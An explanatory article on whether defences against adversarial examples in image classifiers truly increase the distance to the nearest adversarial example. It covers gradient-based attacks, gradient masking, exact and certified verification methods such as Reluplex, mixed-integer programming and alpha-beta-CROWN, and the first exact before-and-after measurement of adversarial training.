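# Do Defences Increase the Distance to the Nearest Adversarial Example?

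## What would it mean for a defence to increase the distance?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though it lies very close to one the model classifies correctly. Usually the input is an image whose pixel values someone has changed by amounts too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph without changing any pixel by more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

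A defence is a change to a model or its training meant to prevent such errors. The obvious way to judge a defence is to count how many attacks succeed before and after applying it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a classifier of handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of their altered images before they trained it on such images, and 17.9% afterwards.

A drop like that may mean that the nearest adversarial examples are now further away, or that they are as close as before but the attack no longer finds them. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, distinguish "true" robustness, which pushes the model's decision boundary away from the data, from "false" robustness, which only stops a particular attack. Counting an attack's successes cannot show which of the two a defence has achieved. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness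 of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that testing a defence only against heuristic attacks gives no guarantee that it made the model more robust at all. Answering the question therefore requires a distance defined without reference to any attack.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 without changing their order, so the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits, and a positive margin means the prediction is correct. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. A tie counts as an error here, so that "the nearest adversarial example" is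 a definite point.

Most of the networks in this literature use a component called a ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its output is flat wherever the input is negative.

The gradient of a quantity is the list of its rates of change, one for each variable. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. An attacker uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to change each one. The gradient only describes how the loss changes right around the current image. If the loss is flat there, the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to go, even if a misclassified image is close by.

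### Three norms, and any wrong label or a chosen one

Judging whether an adversarial example is "close" to the original requires a way to measure the change, and three are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. None of them perfectly matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, though they use such norms themselves.

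Distances measured in different norms are not comparable. For any change to n pixels, the L-infinity size is at most the L2 size, which is at most the L1 size, which is at most n times the L-infinity size. Images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so an L1 distance can be anything from 1 to 784 times the L-infinity distance. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives an exact rule for flat decision boundaries. The distance from x to the boundary w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b| divided by a norm of w, which is the L-infinity norm for an L1 distance, the L2 norm for an L2 distance, and the L1 norm for an L-infinity distance.

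Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack looks for an image that the model gives one particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The untargeted distance is therefore the smallest of the targeted distances over all the wrong classes. Some studies instead report the average of the targeted distances, and a defence can increase one of these measures without increasing the other. Suppose an image has two wrong classes, at distances 0.05 and 0.25, and a defence increases the second distance to 0.45. The average rises from 0.15 to 0.25, but the untargeted distance is still 0.05, so an attacker who accepts any error needs no larger a change to the image than before.

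### Minimum distance and robust accuracy

The minimum distance of an input x with correct label y is

d(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ over all valid images x′ to which the model gives a label other than y.

If the model already misclassifies x, then d(x) = 0, so a model with 80% accuracy has a distance of zero on a fifth of its test inputs.

Many papers report robust accuracy instead. They fix a limit epsilon (ε) on the size of the change and give R(ε), the share of test inputs with d(x) greater than ε. These are the inputs the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. R(0) is ordinary accuracy, and R(ε) never rises as ε grows.

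The two measures carry the same information in different forms. Take a single input. The condition d(x) > ε holds for every ε from 0 up to d(x) and for none beyond, so that input contributes a strip of height one and length d(x) to the area under the curve. Averaging over inputs gives

mean of d(x) = ∫ R(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 upwards.

*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) contains the same result in its own notation, with robustness as the area under a margin curve. The identity holds only if misclassified inputs count as zero. Some studies leave them out, which divides the mean by the accuracy and can change whether a defence appears to help. For example, if a defence increases the average distance of correctly classified inputs by 10% but lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%, the area shrinks by 1%, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

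A single value of ε shows one point on the curve, and the curves of two models can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared several published models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under L-infinity changes. One came from adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and another from a method that trains against a robust loss. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel the adversarially trained model did better, with 38% errors against 43%. At 4/255 it did worse, 68% against 57%, and at 8/255 worse still, 92% against 73%. Either model could be "the more robust one" in a paper that reported a single limit, and 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed did report only one. (Their own figures come from attacks, so the true error rates may be higher.)

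When all inputs lie at nearly the same distance from their nearest adversarial example, the choice of summary statistic hardly matters. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a study of an artificial classification task, the distances cluster so tightly that their mean roughly equals the ε at which robust accuracy is 50%. Distances may not cluster this way in natural image datasets, so it is safer to compare the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

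### Attacks, and training against them

Three attacks recur throughout this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step to x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back within the limit ε after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where δ is the change to the image and f stays above zero until the model gives the label the attacker wants. It also searches for a suitable constant c.

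The Carlini-Wagner attack returns an attack distance directly. With FGSM or PGD, a tester has to repeat the attack with different limits on the size of the change, and the attack distance is the size of the smallest change that caused an error.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

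min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep the loss low under those changes. If we could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough maximum loss would guarantee that no permitted change to a training image causes an error.

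In practice the trainer runs an attack, usually PGD, and uses whatever change the attack finds. The attack can miss the worst change, so the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that this bound is loosest for weights that make the attack weak. Those weights look better than they are, and an optimiser can drift towards them. Training can therefore in principle reduce its loss by weakening its own attack, without changing the distance.

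The formula also doesn't reward any distance beyond ε. Risse and colleagues found that the error curve for some models trained with a margin penalty plus adversarial training changed slope at about the ε used in training. They thought this might be a sign that the models had overfitted to that ε.

### What attacks and certificates can establish

The minimum distance d(x) is no greater than the distance from x to any adversarial example, so an attack distance is an upper bound on d(x). A stronger attack can only lower this bound. A certified distance is a radius within which a proof excludes every adversarial example, so it is a lower bound on d(x); *CNN-Cert* (2018) gives a compact definition in these terms. Carlini and Wagner noted early on that proofs are sound but much harder to carry out than attacks, while a weak attack gives an upper bound that may be useless.

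Call the minimum distance after a defence, divided by the minimum distance before it, the true gain. Bounds on the two distances give bounds on their ratio. The smallest possible ratio pairs the lowest value after with the highest value before, and the greatest does the reverse:

certified distance after / attack distance before ≤ true gain ≤ attack distance after / certified distance before

The smaller the gap between the certified distance and the distance an attack finds, the more precisely we know the true distance. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured this gap for L-infinity changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks of several sizes trained in several ways. The distance PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest certificates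 that a large family of methods allows, and the gap barely narrowed.

In an invented example, attack distances of 0.05 before a defence and 0.20 after it suggest a fourfold gain. If the certified distances are 1.5 times smaller, at about 0.033 and 0.133, the inequality puts the true gain between 2.7 and 6, so the defence has certainly worked. If they are five times smaller, at 0.01 and 0.04, the true gain could be anywhere between 0.8 and 20, so the defence might even have brought the adversarial examples closer. The lower end is what matters for proving that a defence works, and it depends on the certificate for the defended model but not on the one for the original.

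A wide gap can come from a loose certified distance rather than a weak attack. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that their certified distances on small networks were only a third to a half as long as the exact ones. Exact distances remove the uncertainty, but computing them requires a complete verifier, a program that either proves that no adversarial example lies within ε or returns one, given enough time.

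### When the measured gain is wrong

Most evaluations have attack distances only, and the ratio they report is the measured gain: attack distance after, divided by attack distance before. Define the attack error on a model as the attack distance divided by the minimum distance. It equals 1 for a perfect attack and is greater than 1 for any other. An attack distance is then the minimum distance times the attack error, and substituting this above and below the line gives

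measured gain = true gain × (attack error after / attack error before)

The formula is exact for a single input. It also holds for averages over the same set of inputs if each attack error is the ratio of the two averages.

An inaccurate attack can still measure the gain correctly, as long as it is equally inaccurate on both models. If it overshoots by 30% both before and after the defence, the error cancels. But near-perfect performance on the undefended model does not guarantee the same on the defended one, which is a different function with different gradients. An illusory gain is a rise in attack error mistaken for a rise in distance. Conversely, if a defence makes the model easier to attack well, the attack error falls and the measured gain understates the true one.

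*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports both attack distances and exact L-infinity distances for 35 pairs of image and target label, on a small digit classifier with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the average attack distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a measured gain of 4.29, and the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a true gain of 4.23. The attack error, which is the ratio of attack distance to exact distance, was 1.08 before and 1.09 after, so its change accounts for only about 1% of the measured gain.

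### A defence that moves nothing

A two-pixel image is enough to show the opposite case. Both pixels take values in [0, 1] and start at 0, and s is their sum. There are two classes, and the starting image belongs to the first.

Before the defence, the margin is 0.5 − 2s, which reaches zero at s = 0.25. The smallest change that achieves this depends on the norm. In L-infinity, it raises both pixels by 0.125, so the distance is 0.125. In L1, only the total change matters, so the distance is 0.25. In L2, the nearest point is again (0.125, 0.125), at a distance of about 0.177. The rule for flat boundaries gives the same distances, dividing 0.5 by 4, 2 and about 2.83 respectively.

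After the defence, the margin is 0.3 − 2·ReLU(s − 0.1). It stays at 0.3 until s passes 0.1, then falls to zero at s = 0.25, where the original margin also reaches zero. The two networks give the same label to every possible image, so all three distances are unchanged and the true gain is exactly 1.

On the first network, the loss rises with either pixel, so FGSM adds ε to each and s becomes 2ε. The first error appears at ε = 0.125, which is the true minimum distance, so the attack error is 1. On the second network, the starting point is on the flat part of the ReLU, where the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image for every ε. PGD from the same starting point never moves, however many steps it takes. A tester who trusted this result would report 100% robust accuracy at every ε, when the true value is zero from 0.125 onwards.

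If the tester falls back on the brightest image, (1, 1), which the second network does misclassify, the measured L-infinity distance is 1. The measured gain is then 1/0.125 = 8, all of it due to attack error. The table adds a third network, with margin 0.5 − s, as an example of a defence that works.

| Network | Margin | Minimum distance (L-infinity) | Attack distance | Attack error | Measured gain | True gain |
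|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 − 2s | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | – | – |
| Flat at the start | 0.3 − 2·ReLU(s − 0.1) | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Real defence | 0.5 − s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Judged by attack distance, the useless defence looks four times as good as the real one.

The same two pixels show that a gain in distance depends on the norm. Suppose a defence makes the network ignore the second pixel, so that the margin is 0.5 − 2a, where a is the value of the first. An error now requires a = 0.25, a distance of 0.25 in all three norms. Compared with the original network, the L-infinity distance doubles, the L2 distance grows by a factor of 1.41, and the L1 distance does not change.

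The flat network is an example of gradient masking, where gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain nearby. In this case, the masking is easy to get past. The image (0.125, 0.125) that FGSM found on the first network also fools the second. Random starting points, which Mądry and colleagues use with PGD, work too. About 68% of the valid images within 0.125 of the start have s above 0.1, and from any of those the gradient leads straight to the error. But a slightly different network, with margin 0.02 − 2·ReLU(s − 0.24), is flat almost all the way to the boundary. Only about one random start in 310 lands where the gradient is not zero, yet this network still labels every image exactly as the undefended network does.

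## How is the nearest adversarial example found and proved nearest?

A complete verifier checks every image within a given distance at once, using the network's formula instead of following gradients. It can do this because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces.

### Fixing each ReLU as on or off

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The other operations in a simple classifier are weighted sums. Once we fix every ReLU as on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and so is the difference between any two logits. The condition for a ReLU to be on is a linear inequality in the pixels. Finding the smallest L-infinity or L1 change that causes an error is then a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

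The network with margin 0.3 − 2·ReLU(s − 0.1), which stopped FGSM and PGD in the two-pixel example, has one ReLU and so two cases. Solving them doesn't use the gradient at the starting image, which is zero. If the ReLU is off, the margin is 0.3 and the network makes no error. If it is on, the margin is 0.5 − 2s, the same as on the undefended network, so the minimum L-infinity distance is again 0.125.

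The problem is hard because a network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of on and off, or about 10^15 for 50 ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues, citing the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, note that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, but no known method quickly finds one or rules one out for every network as networks grow. This is the worst case, however. Many combinations cannot occur close to a given image, and practical verifiers get their speed by ruling out many of them at once.

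### Reluplex and binary search

Carlini and colleagues computed their exact distances with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs to networks with ReLUs. Like any complete verifier, it answers a question about one given distance and does not return the minimum distance itself, so they found that by binary search:

1. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack. The distance it finds is the upper end of an interval, and the lower end is 0.
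2. Run Reluplex with the distance halfway between the two ends.
3. If Reluplex returns an adversarial example, lower the upper end to that distance. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower end to it.
4. Repeat until the two ends are less than 0.001 apart, then report the upper end.

Suppose the true distance is 0.039 and the attack found an example at 0.042. The search then runs as follows.

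| Query | Distance | Adversarial example within it? | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | no | 0.0210 to 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | no | 0.0315 to 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.0368 | no | 0.0368 to 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | yes | 0.0368 to 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | no | 0.0381 to 0.0394 |
| 6 | 0.0387 | no | 0.0387 to 0.0394 |

The "yes" comes with an image that anyone can check by running it through the network. The last "no" proves that this image is the nearest to within 0.001, because it also rules out adversarial examples at all smaller distances.

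Each query takes a lot of computation, so it helps to start from a good attack. Narrowing the interval to 0.001 takes six queries from a starting distance of 0.042 and would take ten from 1. L1 searches took longer partly because they started from larger distances. On the undefended network, the attack found an average L1 distance of 7.55, and narrowing an interval of that width to 0.001 takes 13 queries.

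The other reason is the way Carlini and colleagues measured L1 distance. The Reluplex program handled only ReLUs and the L-infinity norm, so they rewrote other functions in terms of ReLUs:

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q

|p| = max(p, −p) = ReLU(2p) − p

The formula for the maximum works because the ReLU adds the difference when p is larger and adds nothing otherwise. This formula allows layers that take the maximum of several values, and the formula for |p| allows L1 distances, which are sums of absolute values. But an L1 distance needs one extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, while the network itself has fewer than 100 hidden units. On the undefended network, 38 of 90 L-infinity searches finished in time, compared with only 6 of 90 L1 searches.

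### The mixed-integer formulation

Tjeng and colleagues wrote the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Weighted sums go in as they are. For a ReLU with input z and output h, suppose we know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The formulation adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and four constraints:

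h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and h ≥ z then allows only inputs that are not positive. When a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z, and h ≥ 0 rules out negative inputs. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The solver can minimise the distance directly, so this method needs no binary search. For L-infinity, the program has one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to any pixel, and the solver makes it as small as possible. For L1, there is one such variable per pixel, and the solver minimises their sum. L2 needs a solver for quadratic objectives. None of these norms adds a binary variable, so L1 takes far less computation here than in Reluplex. To measure only robust accuracy, a user can fix ε and check whether any error exists within that distance.

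A solver usually begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program but allows outputs that the real network cannot produce. If z lies between −1 and 3, a true ReLU outputs 0 at z = 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.75. With looser bounds of −3 and 9, they allow up to 2.25. When the relaxed answer is inconclusive because it is too loose, the solver branches, treating a = 0 and a = 1 as separate problems. Tight bounds l and u on z therefore greatly reduce branching.

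The bounds l and u can also remove a binary variable. The ReLU is off for every permitted image if u ≤ 0, and on for every permitted image if l ≥ 0. The unit is called stable in either case and unstable otherwise. In the flat two-pixel network, the input to the ReLU is s − 0.1. Within 0.04 of the starting image, s is at most 0.08, so the ReLU is always off and the margin is 0.3 everywhere, which proves that there is no adversarial example within that distance. Within 0.2, the input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the unit is unstable.

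Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds with interval arithmetic and linear programming. Interval arithmetic is fast, but it combines the extreme values of a unit's inputs as if they varied independently. The inputs to a deep layer all depend on the same pixels, so the bounds become too wide. Solving a linear program for each bound is slower but gives tighter bounds. Their method, progressive bounds tightening, starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for units that might still be stable. On one MNIST network, this cut the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. Computing bounds only over images within ε, instead of over all valid images, made the verifier about 16 times faster, and keeping separate values for l and u, instead of one symmetric bound, made it about 1,300 times faster.

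For L-infinity distances on small MNIST networks, the verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues, so some of the difference may come from the hardware. The verifier also handled a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching its time limit on only 0.31% of images. This problem was easier than the network's size suggests, because on average only 1,906 of the ReLUs were unstable.

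The number of unstable units depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One, trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The other, trained adversarially, had 546 and took 136 seconds. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the computation needed for complete verification as exponential in the number of unstable units.

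A defence can change how much computation it takes to measure the distance, as well as the distance itself. In the Reluplex experiments, 81 of 90 L-infinity searches finished on the adversarially trained network, compared with 38 on the undefended one. It is more useful for searches to finish on the defended network, since that is the one that needs a certificate.

### Branch and bound with bound propagation

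Solving a linear program at every branch is slow on large networks. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN instead mostly uses bound propagation, which runs efficiently on graphics processors. It won the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025 (Le and Cao, 2026, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*) and again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

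Bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through zero with any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. A simple formula gives the function's minimum over all permitted changes, and if that minimum is positive, there is no adversarial example within ε. If it isn't, the verifier branches on an unstable ReLU and computes new bounds for each case.

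A small example shows both steps. Let the margin be 0.2 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.2), with z between −1 and 1. The first ReLU is always at least as large as the second, so the margin never falls below 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and only proves that the margin is at least −0.6. With the straight lines, ReLU(z) ≥ αz and ReLU(z − 0.2) ≤ 0.4(z + 1), so

margin ≥ −0.2 + (α − 0.4)·z

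With α = 0, the lowest value of this bound is still −0.6, but with α = 0.4 it is −0.2. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses gradient ascent to choose good slopes, which is what "alpha" in its name refers to.

The bound is still negative, so the verifier branches on ReLU(z). If z is at least 0, then ReLU(z) = z and ReLU(z − 0.2) ≤ 0.8z, so the margin is at least 0.2 + 0.2z. If z is below 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is exactly 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. In a deep network, z is the input to a hidden unit, so a condition such as z ≥ 0 cannot be imposed just by narrowing a pixel's range. The "beta" part of the method builds these conditions into the bounds.

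A real network may need many branches, and in the worst case the verifier has to split every unstable ReLU. Alpha-beta-CROWN also adds constraints called cutting planes to tighten its bounds, and it uses the mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually that no change up to a fixed ε alters the label. Solving one instance is therefore like filling in one row of the binary-search table, and finding a minimum distance requires solving several instances.

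Ladner and colleagues list 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks for 2026. The ordinary image classifiers include fully connected networks with 575,000 and 1.1 million parameters. They also include residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The largest is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The 2025 competition also included the CIFAR-100 and VGG-16 benchmarks, according to the teams' entries in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

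These are the sizes of the networks the organisers set, and a tool may solve only some of the instances for a network. The VGG-16 instances range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528, and a proof about a single value is a far smaller task. The CIFAR-100 instances, however, are harder than average, because the team that proposed the benchmark removed images that a basic bound-propagation method could already verify.

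Current verifiers can fail even on small datasets. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five leading verifiers on 90 instances with fully connected MNIST networks. With six minutes per instance, the best verifier solved 47 and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 41. The tests ran on CPUs, which puts alpha-beta-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed for GPUs. The researchers also built 31 instances by computing the exact minimum distance and then choosing an ε below it, often only slightly. The verifiers solved between 19 and 27 of these in ten minutes. A binary search for the minimum distance always ends with queries like these, because its interval narrows around the true distance.

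Allowing more time may not help much. Le and Cao observe that alpha-beta-CROWN found the vast majority of its 2025 solutions within five minutes, and then the number levelled off. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time by verifying similar images together. Their verifier, BaVerLy, analyses each image separately through the early layers and then treats a small group as one problem. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes the image that appears to be the cause and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying images one by one. This helps in evaluating a defence, which requires measurements on many images and two networks, but it doesn't change the exponential growth.

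### What a timeout leaves

A search that runs out of time only narrows the distance to an interval. Carlini and colleagues used the upper end of that interval, so their averages over all 90 searches mix exact distances with upper bounds. They also reported separate averages for the searches that finished.

Timeouts also leave robust accuracy known only to within a range. For the adversarially trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues could show only that between 4.21% and 7.21% of test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within 0.1. For a network trained with another kind of certificate, the range was 14.36% to 30.81%. They resolved every test image for two networks, one of which had an error rate of exactly 4.38% at ε = 0.1. They describe this as the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier.

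An interval can still show that a defence works, as long as its lower end lies above the attack distance on the undefended network.

Incomplete verifiers, which use bounds like those above but never branch, can leave a wide gap between the certified distance and the true one even when they finish. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of them with exact distances on small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks. In L-infinity, even the best certified distance was less than half the true one, in line with Weng and colleagues' earlier findings. The gap was wider for deeper networks.

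The gap can also differ between two networks, so an improvement in certified results may only mean that a network has become easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the network whose error rate lay between 14.36% and 30.81% and set the smallest 80% of weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. The share of images on which the solver timed out fell from 16% to 3%. The upper limit on the error rate, which is the certified result, fell to 18.26%, while the lower limit, which is the share of images with a known error, rose slightly to 15.03%. The two ranges overlap, so these figures do not show that the change made the network more robust.

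### Can the proof be wrong?

A verifier can produce wrong results even when the mathematics behind it is correct. If it returns an "adversarial example" that the network classifies correctly, running the network reveals the error. A false proof of robustness is harder to notice. In a binary search, it raises the lower end of the search interval above the true distance, and no later query goes below it. The reported distance is therefore too large, as it would be with a weak attack.

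Rounding is one source of mistakes. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a limited number of digits. This means the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Rounding also differs between machines. The organisers of the 2025 competition told participants on the VNN-COMP mailing list that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one kind of hardware but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

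The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that the old tolerance slightly enlarged the set of permitted inputs, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software. If the network's output misses the condition for an error by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that software also rounds.

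Near the decision boundary, such differences barely affect the distance. In the undefended two-pixel network, the margin falls by 4 for each unit of L-infinity distance, so an error of 0.0001 in the margin shifts the distance by 0.000025, far too little to explain a doubling. Ordinary networks may behave similarly, but someone can build a network to exploit a verifier's weaknesses, as Le and Cao report that Jia and Rinard did in 2021.

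Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) tested six general-purpose software verifiers on networks written in C, and all six gave many wrong verdicts relative to right ones, probably because they did not fully support mathematical functions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), by Manino and colleagues, extended this benchmark and found that half the software verifiers tested still gave a notable number of wrong verdicts. Le and Cao put the overall share of wrong verdicts at 3%. These tools check software in general, so the figure is not an error rate for alpha-beta-CROWN or other specialised verifiers. Manino and colleagues also report that most or all of the errors in most leading software verifiers have since been fixed, partly because the benchmark exposed them.

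Specialised verifiers have been hard to check for lack of test cases with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the competition's organisers generally don't know the true answer to an instance in advance. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong result and gains 10 for a right one, but only if someone can show whether the result is right. Troxell and colleagues point out that the organisers treat an instance as robust if no tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

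Troxell and colleagues therefore built VeriStress-GT, a set of networks that are robust by construction. One type pairs two ReLUs whose inputs differ only by a constant, as in the example with ReLU(z) and ReLU(z − 0.2), so that their difference is never negative. All 225 instances they tested were robust, but several verifiers reported some as not robust. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for instance when ε was 0.999 times the exact minimum distance. They computed that distance with a mixed-integer solver, which has tolerances of its own.

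They found a more serious error when they set ε above the exact distance, which guaranteed that an adversarial example existed within ε. A popular verifier still reported some networks as robust, because of a bug in how it handled conditions of the form "this or that". Questions about untargeted distance take this form because any wrong label counts. The developers have since corrected the bug, but an evaluation that used the faulty version could have overestimated the distance by any amount.

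### Making proofs checkable

A verifier can output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For a linear problem, the proof can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. For example, to prove that the flat two-pixel network has no adversarial example within 0.12, the proof covers two cases. If the ReLU is off, the margin is 0.3, but an error would need it to be at most 0. If the ReLU is on, an error would need the two pixels to add up to at least 0.25, but each is at most 0.12, so their sum is at most 0.24. The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic, which it can do with exact fractions, and that the two cases cover every possibility.

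A proof for a real network needs such an argument for every branch, so it can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about making these proofs smaller. Even a checked proof applies to the network only as a formula in exact arithmetic, so rounding needs separate treatment. The verifier PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, accounts for rounding in its bounds when run on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

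Independent checking is more useful when verifiers change quickly. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was a new verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. If no checkable proof is available, a tester can still run strong attacks below the certified distance. Finding an adversarial example there would disprove the certified distance, but finding none would not confirm it.

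## What did the first before-and-after measurement show?

In 2017, new defences against adversarial examples rarely survived the next attack designed against them. Carlini and colleagues wanted an evaluation that no later attack could overturn, so they computed exact minimum distances to adversarial examples for the same network with and without a defence. They chose adversarial training as the defence, as Mądry and colleagues had described it a few months earlier.

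The study came out in September 2017, and the four researchers revised it in February 2018 without changing the reported gain in distance. The first version called the images the search returns "ground-truth adversarial examples", and the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* lists the method as the "ground truth attack".

The first version described the result as the first proof that any defence had increased robustness. The revision limited this claim to defences not designed to be proven secure, because training methods that came with their own certificates had appeared by then. In the same month as the revision, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference relied on a form of gradient masking, so a proof that a defence had moved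 adversarial examples farther away was unusual.

### The networks and the images

The network classifies MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and has only 24 units in each hidden layer. It had to be small for Reluplex to finish. Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a further layer of 1,024 units. They trained it against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel.

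Carlini and colleagues picked ten test images, one for each digit. Each image has nine wrong labels, which gives 90 pairs of image and target label. They ran the binary search to a precision of 0.001 for every pair, on both networks and in both the L-infinity and L1 norms, for a total of 360 searches.

### A fourfold increase

Reluplex solved 35 of the 90 pairs in L-infinity on both networks, and the average minimum distance for those pairs rose from 0.039 to 0.165. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, an attacker who could previously cause the chosen error by changing each pixel by about 10 steps now needed to change each by about 42.

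The average distance with the defence is 4.23 times the average without it, an increase of 323%. Carlini and colleagues write that the defence improves the distance "by an average of 423%", but 423% is the new distance as a percentage of the old one.

The ratio is slightly uncertain even for these pairs, because each reported distance can be too large by up to 0.001. Allowing for both this error and the rounding in the published averages, the true ratio is between 4.1 and 4.4.

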